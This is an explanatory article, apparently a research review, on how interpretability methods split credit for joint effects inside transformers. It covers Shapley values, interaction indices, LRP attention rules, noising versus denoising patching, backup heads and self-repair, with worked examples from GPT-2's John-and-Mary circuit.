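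Il Idrissi and colleagues go further and argue that completeness is the only one of Shapley's axioms that matters for interpretation, because it connects the scores to the quantity being explained. The axioms concern how to summarise the coalition values, and no summary can correct a poor choice of those values. The researchers recommend choosing a sharing rule to suit its purpose. In one of their examples, a model adds two independent inputs and does not use a third, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Shapley values attribute 20 percent of the output's variance to the unused input. A rule based on proportional shares attributes none to it and 50 percent to each of the others.

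Their position fits the theorems better than the claim that axioms reveal the true split. But completeness alone rules out very little, so the choice of split has to depend mostly on the purpose. Not everyone accepts completeness, either. Chang and colleagues give up this axiom, and a commenter on the Apollo Research post doubted that any sensible method could satisfy it. One reply was that scores without such a constraint hardly count as attributions.

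### The same problem with pairs

Researchers can avoid splitting the −3 between A and B by reporting it as a score for the pair. But with three or more components, if they report nothing larger than pairs, they still have to allocate the three-way effect among the scores they do report. The three-component game has a dividend of +6 for AB and −6 for ABC, and three complete interaction indices distribute the −6 differently.

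| Index, up to pairs | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Augmented recursive Shapley | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 4.67 | −1.33 | −1.33 |

The Shapley-Taylor index leaves the smaller groups' dividends unchanged and divides each larger group's dividend equally among the pairs inside it, so each pair gets −2. Faith-Shap uses the scores that best reproduce the coalition values without a three-way term, while matching the empty and full sets exactly. Here its predictions are off by 1 for each of the other six sets. The Shapley-Taylor scores are exact for single components but off by 2 for every pair. The augmented recursive index, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe in their 2023 paper, spreads the −6 over both single components and pairs.

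C has no effect on its own, but its individual score is zero, positive or negative depending on the index. Axioms again produce a unique answer only by including a sharing rule. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap share some axioms. Shapley-Taylor also requires that effects involving more components than the largest groups reported go only to those groups, while Faith-Shap requires the scores to be a best fit.

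The indices for gradual changes have the same problem. Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice, gives the pair in xy² a score of only 4/9. It assigns 1/9 to x and 4/9 to y individually, even though neither variable has any effect while the other is zero.

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap always give the same values if the researcher reports groups of every size, because each group then receives its own Harsanyi dividend and no dividend has to be divided among smaller groups. But even a small language model has far too many groups of heads to report them all.

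## How do current tools split the products inside a transformer?

Most attribution tools still give single scores, so they need rules for dividing joint effects, which arise even inside one attention head. For each position in the text, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one position's query by another position's key to get an attention score. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. Many newer language models also have gated MLPs, in which one branch of the layer, the gate, multiplies the other. Normalisation layers divide activations by a measure of their overall size. In all these places, the effect of one quantity depends on another, and the tool usually splits the credit by a built-in rule.

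### One product, four answers

Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, which adds 2 to the head's output.

| Rule | Weight | Value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Freeze the weight | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Split equally | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value, measured from an altered prompt | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Gradient times input multiplies each factor by the rate at which the output changes with it. With a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, each factor gets a credit of 2, so the credits add up to twice the product. Freezing treats the weight as a constant, which makes the output linear in the value and gives the value all the credit. This is equivalent to using a reference in which the weight is 0.5 and the value is 0. An equal split is the Shapley value when both references are zero.

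The last row uses a hypothetical altered prompt on which the weight is 0.1 and the value is 2, so the output is 0.2. Changing only the weight to 0.5 raises the output to 1, while changing only the value to 4 raises it to 0.4. Averaging over both orders gives the weight two-thirds of the total change of 1.8, whereas freezing the weight would give it no credit.

### Freezing attention and normalisation

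Several of these rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output backwards as "relevance", dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, which is completeness applied at every step.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient times input breaks this requirement in two parts of a transformer. In attention heads, the total relevance can change by an amount that depends on how the attention scores vary with the inputs they weight. In normalisation layers, nearly all the relevance disappears. Doubling the activations also doubles the number they are divided by, so the output barely changes and the gradient along the activations is close to zero. With a variance of 1 and the usual constant of one millionth in the denominator, about a millionth of the relevance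 remains.

Their solution was to treat both the attention weights and the normalisation denominator as constants during the backward pass. This takes a few small code changes, but it also disconnects the queries, which the researchers acknowledge implicitly get zero relevance.

To test the rules, they started with an empty sentence, added words from most to least relevant, and measured how quickly the model's probability for the correct label rose. On one set of film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847. Freezing attention raised this only to 0.855, freezing normalisation raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908. On another set, freezing attention alone made the score slightly worse. Freezing attention helped more in a second test, which removed the least relevant words first. Adding it to frozen normalisation reduced the error on the first set of reviews from 1.78 to 1.56. Overall,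 these results support freezing normalisation more strongly than freezing attention.

Frozen normalisation ignores a component's effect on the denominator. Suppose an activation of 6 is divided by 3, giving 2. If another component writes a large vector that raises the denominator to 4, the result falls to 1.5. With the denominator frozen, that component gets no credit for the reduction.

### Splitting attention equally

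Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected that freezing attention prevents any attribution to queries and keys. Their method splits each product's relevance equally between the attention weight and the value, a rule they derive both from the Shapley value with a zero reference and from a Taylor expansion. The method then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the attention scores, and splits each score's relevance equally between query and key. For normalisation, they keep Ali and colleagues' rule.

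The softmax step is less simple than the equal split. The relevance of a score is

score × (relevance of its weight − its weight × total relevance of all the weights).

Suppose a head attends to two positions, each with a score of 1 and therefore a weight of 0.5, and the values are 4 and 0. The equal split gives relevance 1 to the first weight and 0 to the second. The formula then gives 0.5 to the first score and −0.5 to the second. These sum to 0, so the remaining 1 unit of relevance goes to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term by pointing out that softmax produces equal weights, not zeros, when all its inputs are zero. Alternatives that forced all the relevance onto the scores produced relevance values as large as 10^15.

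However, the formula's result changes when the same constant is added to every score. If both scores were 3, the weights and the output would be the same, but the relevances would be 1.5 and −1.5. The relevances of the queries and keys can therefore differ even when the head does exactly the same thing.

In tests that removed words in order of relevance, the equal-split method did better than frozen attention on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, scoring 10.93 against 7.85 on Wikipedia text. On a question-answering task with Mixtral 8x7B, it ranked a word from the correct answer first 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for frozen attention. But Achtibat and colleagues link the Mixtral gap to the model's expert layers, which contain further softmaxes and products. In an image model with only standard layers, where both methods used the same rule for linear layers, the equal-split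 method scored 6.19 and frozen attention 6.06. These results support the tool as a whole more than the choice to give half of each attention product to the weight.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) ranked the two methods differently, based on how well each matched leave-one-out scores for words. In BERT, an older language model, frozen attention had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out on short film reviews, and the equal-split method had 0.22. On longer reviews the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Freezing helped most in the middle and later layers.

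The comparison shows that the preferred rule depends on the test. Agreement with leave-one-out doesn't make a split correct, because leave-one-out would credit each factor of 0.5 × 4 with the full product, 2.

You and colleagues also found that equal splitting is sensitive to how the network groups its multiplications, as in the earlier example with three inputs. They trained a small attention network on handwritten digits without softmax, so multiplying queries by keys first or keys by values first gives the same output. The equal-split scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores. Softmax prevents this regrouping in an ordinary transformer, so the experiment shows a weakness in the rule but doesn't measure its effect on language models.

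### Gates

Some tools freeze one factor in some products and split the credit in others. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) freezes attention weights and normalisation denominators, but splits the credit for the product in a gated MLP equally between its two factors. Li and Subramani use the same combination in their work on circuits.

The rule halves the gradient because both branches of a gated MLP read the same input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) explains this by treating the nonlinear part of the gate as a constant multiplier. Doubling the input then doubles both branches and quadruples their product, so gradient times input gives twice the correct total. Without the halving, every path through a gated layer would count double.

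This restores completeness, but so would freezing the gate and giving all the relevance to the other branch. Jafari and colleagues justify both of their rules by the need to conserve relevance, but that doesn't explain why attention weights should get none and gates should get half.

The choice matters because RelP estimates the effects of patches by multiplying the change in a component's activation by a modified gradient, which takes far less computation than running each patch. Halving the gradient at a product gives the exact effect when a patch reduces both factors to zero, but underestimates it when only one goes to zero. Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a branch of 4. If a patch reduces only the branch to 0, the output falls by 2, but the halved gradient gives an estimate of 1. If the patch reduces both factors to 0, the output again falls by 2, and the halved gradient gives the correct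 estimate, while the ordinary gradient gives 4.

RelP nevertheless approximates patching well in some models. On 100 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts, its scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of actual patches, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. The half rule did not contribute to this improvement, because GPT-2 has no gated MLPs. RelP also did better than ordinary gradients on Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have gated MLPs, but those comparisons changed several rules at once, so they don't isolate the half rule's effect.

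A more cautious approach is to use such scores to choose what to test. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP to find neurons involved in matching verbs to their subjects, and treats the results as hypotheses. For attention heads, it instead measures directly whether each is necessary and sufficient.

### Why a head attends where it does

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic also froze attention to build attribution graphs, which show how a model's internal features contribute to one another and to an output on a particular prompt. A feature is a unit that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers replaced the model's MLP layers with a trained substitute made of features, so any multiplication inside an MLP becomes part of the substitute. They then froze the attention weights and normalisation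 denominators, which makes each feature's input a sum of contributions from earlier features, with no interaction left to divide.

They argue that this makes attribution well defined and separates two tasks: explaining what a model does given its attention pattern, and explaining the pattern itself. The graphs address only the first. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but not to the earlier "Aunt" that helps the model find "Sally". Similarly, when the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options without showing how the model picked that option. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

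Freezing also affects predictions about interventions. When the researchers perturbed features, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar in the original model and in the version with frozen parts, but the differences grew in later layers. The sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions, and the researchers suspect the missing normalisation is one reason.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took up the second task. Before softmax, an attention score is a product of query and key. If the query is the sum of two features' contributions, q1 + q2, and the key is k1 + k2, the score is

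q1·k1 + q1·k2 + q2·k1 + q2·k2.

The method attributes each of these terms to a pair of query and key features, so it doesn't have to divide the term between them. Real scores also include terms for biases and for anything the features don't capture.

Keeping pairs together helps explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku says whether a banana is yellow. In one set of heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lowers it. A second set has the opposite pattern. A single score for "banana" would hide that its effect changes sign with the colour. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from yes to no.

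In the "Aunt Sally" example, the pairs show heads matching the current context to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing those features from the keys of the relevant heads made the model predict other typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". This is direct evidence for a part of the mechanism that frozen attention leaves out.

The method still doesn't fully explain attention weights. Softmax normalizes scores across positions, so one position's weight can rise because another's score falls. The list of pairs can also be very long, since 100 active features on each side give 10,000 pairs. To make this more manageable, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small number of interpretable subspaces in which queries and keys align.

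Kamath and colleagues keep the two parts separate instead of combining them into one division of credit. When they calculate how much a head contributes to a link between features, they still multiply by the observed attention weight. For the product of 0.5 and 4, their method gives a contribution of 2 along the value path and a separate list of the pairs behind the score that produced the 0.5 weight.

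### Queries, keys and values as players

*Circuit Fingerprints* applies the Shapley value to the eight combinations of a head's clean and corrupted query, key and value. For each combination, it measures how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. The researchers find this direction by running each answer word through the model on its own and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

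Because each mixture goes through the head's actual attention calculation, this method needs no separate rule for softmax.

The researchers took heads from the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small and plotted each head's relative shares on a triangle with one corner for each channel. For the name movers, the query had the largest share, whereas a method that freezes attention would have given it no credit. The query's large share fits earlier findings that the S-inhibition heads, which make the name movers attend less to the repeated name, act mainly by changing the name movers' queries. For the S-inhibition heads themselves, the key dominated.

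A method for finding circuits also uses these shares, and it came close to gradient-based methods but did not beat them. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, its circuits had an error of 0.06, compared with 0.03 for the two gradient methods. This tests the shares only indirectly, because the circuit scores also depend on how strongly earlier components align with each channel. The researchers simplified the calculation by considering only the final word position and ignoring normalisation.

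Credit depends on the corrupted prompt here as much as it does for whole components. If that prompt leaves a head's queries and keys unchanged, they get no credit and the values get all of it, as they would with frozen attention.

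## How large are interactions in language models, and do they change the ranking?

Interactions between whole attention heads can be large enough to move a head from near the top of a ranking to near the bottom. The most detailed measurements come from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who in June 2026 compared the two standard patching experiments, noising and denoising, across several tasks and models. Their main test case was the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small.

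### Four forward passes

Each comparison takes four runs of the model: an ordinary run on the clean prompt, an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt, a denoising run and a noising run. Denoising copies one head's clean activation into the corrupted run, and noising copies that head's corrupted activation into the clean run.

These runs give the four coalition values of a two-player game in which the players are the head and its bypass. The bypass consists of the other heads in the same layer and everything the residual stream carries past the head.

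| | Head corrupted | Head clean |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass corrupted | v(none): corrupted prompt | v(head): denoising |
| Bypass clean | v(bypass): noising | v(both): clean prompt |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the pure indirect effect (PIE), the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the interaction (INT) as

PIE = v(head) − v(none),

NIE = v(both) − v(bypass),

INT = v(both) − v(head) − v(bypass) + v(none).

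Denoising therefore measures PIE, while noising measures NIE, which equals PIE + INT. The names come from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, but their usage varies. The pure indirect effect (PIE) in this study is what Judea Pearl defined in 2001 as the "natural indirect effect."

PIE, the head's add-one-in effect, and NIE, its leave-one-out effect, are also the head's credit under the two possible orders of restoration. The whole interaction goes to whichever component is restored last, which is the bypass in denoising and the head in noising. PIE is just as conditional as NIE, because it describes what the head does while the rest of the model is processing a different prompt. The word "pure" is therefore misleading, since it suggests that PIE is the head's real effect and INT a contamination.

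Head L9H9 has a denoising score of 2.575 and a noising score of 0.294, so its INT is −2.281 and an equal split gives it 1.43. That would rank it first among the 144 heads, since no other head scores above 1.085 by denoising or 1.214 by noising. The choice of score matters even more for L9H6, another name mover. It ranks second by denoising, with 1.085, but 142nd by noising, with −0.473, so by noising it appears to be one of the most harmful heads in the model even though it writes the correct name to the output.

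The equal split of 1.43 is the Shapley value of the two-player game, but not of a game with all 144 heads. Each head has its own bypass and therefore its own game, so the equal splits from the 144 games don't necessarily add up to the total effect.

### When the interaction is small

The size of INT depends on how far the change of prompt moves the activations and on how curved the rest of the computation is. Changing from the corrupted to the clean prompt shifts the head's output by a vector δ_M and its bypass by a vector δ_B. The two add together in the residual stream, so the four runs put the stream at the corners of a parallelogram. PIE is the change in the model's output along one side, and NIE is the change along the opposite side. They differ only if the slope in the direction δ_M changes as the stream moves in the direction δ_B, and a second derivative measures this change. Averaging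 over the parallelogram gives

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B,

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream. It follows that

|INT| ≤ (length of δ_M) × (length of δ_B) × (greatest curvature in the parallelogram).

For the product xy, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the formula reduces to the product of the two changes.

INT is zero if the head's output or its bypass is the same on both prompts, or if the effects of the two changes are additive. The interaction can be smaller than the bound because positive and negative curvature can cancel. In GPT-2 small, interactions still grew roughly in proportion to the distance when the researchers gradually moved the patched activations of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values.

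In compiled transformers, effects mostly add up. Tracr, a tool that translates short programs into transformer weights, stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one variable can produce an interaction only if some operation combines it with another variable that also differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 such programs and found no interaction above 0.00001 in 99 of them. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output. Researchers often use compiled programs to check methods for finding circuits, but a method can pass that check without being tested on interactions as large as L9H9's.

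### How much the rankings disagree

To compare the rankings, the researchers averaged each head's PIE and NIE over many prompt pairs and calculated the rank correlation between the two averages across all heads. A correlation of 1 means that noising and denoising rank the heads in the same order.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
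| John-and-Mary | The names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| John-and-Mary | Three different new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| John-and-Mary | Three different new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

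In the greater-than task, the prompt describes an event that lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a number above 32.

The agreement is close when the two prompts are similar, as the bound suggests. The last two rows show the lowest values the researchers found for these tasks in any model. For the John-and-Mary task, the lowest value came from GPT-2 medium rather than a larger model, so the disagreement does not grow steadily with model size.

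Low correlations somewhat overstate the practical problem, because they give heads that do nothing as much weight as heads that matter. The heads ranked 63rd to 123rd by denoising in GPT-2 small all score between 0.000 and −0.008, so a tiny change can move one of them by dozens of places. But the top of the ranking changes too. The best head by noising ranks 133rd by denoising, and the best head by denoising ranks 12th by noising.

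Choosing a corrupted prompt very similar to the original makes the two methods' rankings more similar, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. If the names only swap places, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so heads that detect the repetition behave similarly on both and get little credit from either method. Noising with swapped names leaves all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three different names.

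### Which heads each method misses

In the circuit for this task, duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and the name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Two negative name movers make the correct answer less likely. The scores below are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. The corrupted prompt in each pair has three new names.

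| Head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) |
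| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) |

Noising underrates the name movers and the backups that resemble them. Four such backups rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Denoising misses the early stages of the circuit. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them, L5H5, does by denoising.

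Denoising misses the early heads partly because the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring an early head cannot help a name mover copy "Mary" from the prompt. Only a head whose clean activation already carries the name can raise the name's logit much. An early head contributes only if the later heads also have the right names available, so the interaction is an AND.

An experiment misses a head when it ranks the head too low to be selected. Researchers can avoid some of these omissions by running both noising and denoising experiments. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the connections between components. They classified connections that only noising finds as parts of AND gates, those that only denoising finds as parts of OR gates, and those that both find as additive. In GPT-2 small, the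 AND gates usually joined heads with different functions, while the OR gates nearly always joined heads with the same function.

To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing the second connection did little further damage in the AND gates but considerably more in the additive groups. The additive groups also contributed much more to the output than the AND and OR gates, so we cannot conclude that joint effects dominate every part of the circuit. The number of connections in each class depended strongly on the search method, which makes these labels unsuitable for estimating how common interactions are.

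### From single heads to groups

Noising scores describe what happens when one head changes. Researchers often use them to choose a set of heads and then ablate the whole set, which brings in interactions among its members. Let Y(C) be the logit difference when the heads in C have their corrupted activations, and let w(C) = Y(none) − Y(C) be the resulting loss. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

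w(C) = the sum of the NIEs of the heads in C + the sum of xINT(T) over every group T of two or more heads in C.

The cross-interaction xINT(T) is

−(the sum of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × Y(R) over every R inside T, including T itself and the empty set).

These terms are the Harsanyi dividends of the ablation game. If we put w into the direct formula for a dividend, Y(none) appears once for every subset of T with alternating signs, so it cancels and leaves xINT(T). The dividend of a single head is its NIE. Because this game measures losses, its signs are the reverse of those for INT. A negative cross-interaction means that each head matters less once the other is gone, as in an AND, and a positive one means that it matters more.

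According to the published scores, the NIEs of the 26 heads in the circuit add up to 5.66, but ablating all 26 together lowers the logit difference by only 4.75. The dividends of the roughly 67 million groups of two or more heads, which measure the cross-interactions, therefore sum to −0.91.

This total is modest because much larger effects cancel. The cross-interactions sum to −3.49 over the 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head it depends on, and to +2.62 over the eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover. The second sum is positive because the harm done by the negative name movers depends on the S-inhibition heads, and removing L8H6 halves that harm. Such a dependence would produce a negative term if the effect were helpful, but it produces a positive one when the effect is harmful. The positive sign therefore does not indicate backup here, and the sign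 of an interaction alone is not enough to identify an AND or an OR.

If we treat the circuit as one player and the remaining 118 heads as the other, the interaction between them is −2.52. Ablating the circuit alone lowers performance by 4.75 and ablating the other heads alone lowers it by 1.44, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating all the heads lowered performance less than ablating the circuit alone.

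| Order of ablation | Circuit (26 heads) | Other heads (118) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 4.75 | −1.08 | 3.68 |
| Other heads first | 2.24 | 1.44 | 3.68 |
| Average | 3.50 | 0.18 | 3.68 |

(Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.) With the circuit intact, the other heads raise the logit difference by 1.44. Without the circuit, they lower the difference by 1.08, pushing the model towards the wrong name. An equal split credits them with 0.18, so a reader could easily think they hardly matter.

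The same analysis showed a new overlap in the greater-than task. Earlier researchers had described the first few MLP layers of GPT-2 small as mostly a chain, in which case ablating one should make the next less important. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 alone lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. This positive cross-interaction means the two layers partly compensate for each other.

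### Backup heads

Researchers knew about compensation well before they measured it as an interaction. The team that first mapped the John-and-Mary circuit in 2022 found its eight backup heads by removing the three name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that whole layers behave similarly during factual recall: removing one attention layer made another contribute more. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads and found "self-repair" in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary text from the training distribution. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes restoring more than the head had contributed. They identified two sources: changes in the final normalisation, and small sets of neurons that normally erase part of a head's signal and erase less when the head is gone.

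Backups are particularly hard to detect with measures taken in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. They therefore measured how much each head's ablation effect grew after they removed the name movers. This growth depends on interactions of every order between the head and the name movers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.941 at distinguishing the eight known backups from other heads, while the best measure from the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

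Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the eight backups behave differently. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, even though all four had a negative INT. The largest responses came from L11H2, whose effect changed from −0.36 to +0.24, and L10H2, whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The negative name mover L10H7 changed even more, from −1.25 to +0.27. Much of the apparent backup behavior therefore comes from heads that are harmful when the name movers are present and stop being harmful when they are absent.

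*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such responses are already present in the intact model and do not switch on in response to damage. For example, suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference and a later head B always subtracts a third of whatever A writes, so the total is 2. If we ablate A, B has nothing to subtract and the total falls to 0. The loss is 2 although A wrote 3, which looks as if B has repaired 1 unit. Ablating B raises the total by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 2. The cross-interaction is therefore 2 − 2 + 1 = +1, which has the sign expected of a backup.

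Cross-interactions between heads in different layers can arise without any curvature, as in this linear example, because a later head recomputes its output when an earlier one changes. INT does require curvature, so noising and denoising agree here: restoring A in the corrupted run and removing it from the clean run both change the total by 2. A linear counterweight explains why an ablation does less damage than a head's direct contribution would suggest, but not why L9H9 scores 2.575 by one method and 0.294 by the other.

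Heads that suppress names could explain it, because their effect also depends on the prompt. When the model is about to predict a name, some heads attend back to where the name appears in the prompt and lower its logit. In the clean run, such a head can cancel part of what L9H9 writes. In the corrupted run, restoring L9H9 brings back the signal for "Mary", but the suppressing head cannot attend to "Mary" because the name is not in the prompt. L10H7 is a likely example, since its effect reverses when the name movers are removed.

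To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. They varied the signal in these neurons in steps, from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of later units. Of 81 units, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the John-and-Mary task also responded roughly in proportion to the signal, all by opposing it.

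This is good evidence that some compensation is a fixed response rather than an emergency mechanism. It does not show how much self-repair works this way, because the researchers selected the units for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", studied only one answer position, and found that the linear relationship broke down beyond the signal's normal range.

### Evidence from larger models

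Most of the detailed numbers above concern one circuit in a small model from 2019. This circuit is unusually well suited to studying interactions because earlier researchers had already tested groups of heads and worked out their roles. Without those labels, a given INT would be hard to interpret. Even within the circuit, the PIE of 22 of the 26 heads varies more between prompts than its average differs from zero, so the averages leave out a lot. Studies of larger models suggest that interactions persist but change in form and size.

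Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the John-and-Mary task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name until the lost direct contribution was about 0.5 logits, then compared this with the actual fall in the logit difference. In the smallest model, the rest of the network made up for slightly more than the whole loss. In the largest, the logit difference still fell by about 0.38.

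Part of the difference came from heads that suppress the predicted name. In the smallest model, they normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, so they had plenty of room to subtract less after the damage. In the largest, they normally subtracted only about 0.2. Other heads also made up for less of the loss as models grew. For name-retrieving heads, leave-one-out scores may therefore be less misleading in large models than in small ones, at least as a measure of what the heads contribute directly.

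The other attention heads still compensated, though. In a second experiment on the 12-billion-parameter model, their net response was only 0.07 logits, but preventing selected heads from responding increased the damage by about 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that positive and negative responses may partly cancel, but have not tested this. The positive response was also spread across more heads in the largest model, where 34 heads accounted for 90 percent of it, compared with one head in the 1-billion-parameter model.

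These results are compatible with the weak rank correlations in larger models. Gupta and colleagues measured compensation for one kind of head, whereas the correlations cover every head and also reflect AND structures, in which early heads depend on later ones.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) tests more directly whether interactions affect which heads a researcher would choose. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice history questions, setting random subsets of heads to zero in three layers at a time. One model of the results gave each head a fixed weight, and another also included interactions. When the researchers used each model to decide which heads to remove, the one with interactions preserved more accuracy on new questions in early, middle and late layers. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in deeper layers, particularly interactions between heads in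 the same layer. Those heads cannot read each other's outputs, so their interactions must arise later in the computation or from the measure. The measure was accuracy, which can produce interactions even when effects on the logits are additive.

Other results are weaker or point the other way. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, looked for a John-and-Mary circuit in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found a measurable interaction in three of five test cases. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) ablated pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The largest interactions were in late layers, but the sum of the interactions on each prompt had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the shortfall of the single-neuron scores. The researchers concluded that the interactions were mostly noise and that an additive ranking was a reasonable first approximation.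 But with only 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.6. The test also used only the sum of the interactions, which can be small because large interactions of opposite sign cancel, as they do in the John-and-Mary circuit.

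## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

Even if everyone agrees to divide joint effects equally and to score heads by their Shapley values, the scores alone may not be enough to work out how the network behaves. Several theorems make this problem precise. Most of them concern input features instead of components, and the best-known one holds even for models without any interactions.

### Different networks, same scores

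Consider the running example and two other hypothetical pairs of heads.

| Network | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(both) | Interaction | Shapley values (A, B) | Loss from removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | −3 | 4.5, 3.5 | 3 |
| Additive | 0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 0 | 4.5, 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Close to an AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | +7 | 4.5, 3.5 | 8 |

All three networks have the same Shapley values, but removing A from the intact network costs 3, 4.5 or 8. With two heads and v(none) = 0, the Shapley value of A is

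(v(both) + v(A) − v(B)) / 2.

The scores here depend only on the total effect and the difference between v(A) and v(B), so any network with a total effect of 8 in which A alone achieves 1 more than B alone has the same scores. Even the direction of A's effect can differ between these networks. If A alone gives 11, B alone gives 10 and the two together give 8, A still scores 4.5, although removing it would raise the behaviour from 8 to 10.

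*Shapley Residuals*, by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, describes this loss geometrically. It treats the Shapley values as the result of an orthogonal projection, which replaces a point with the nearest point in a smaller space. The residual is the part that the projection discards, and its size indicates how poorly an additive summary represents the game. With two heads, the projection discards only the interaction. The loss from removing A equals its Shapley value plus half the interaction, so someone who knows both Shapley values and the interaction can reconstruct the whole table.

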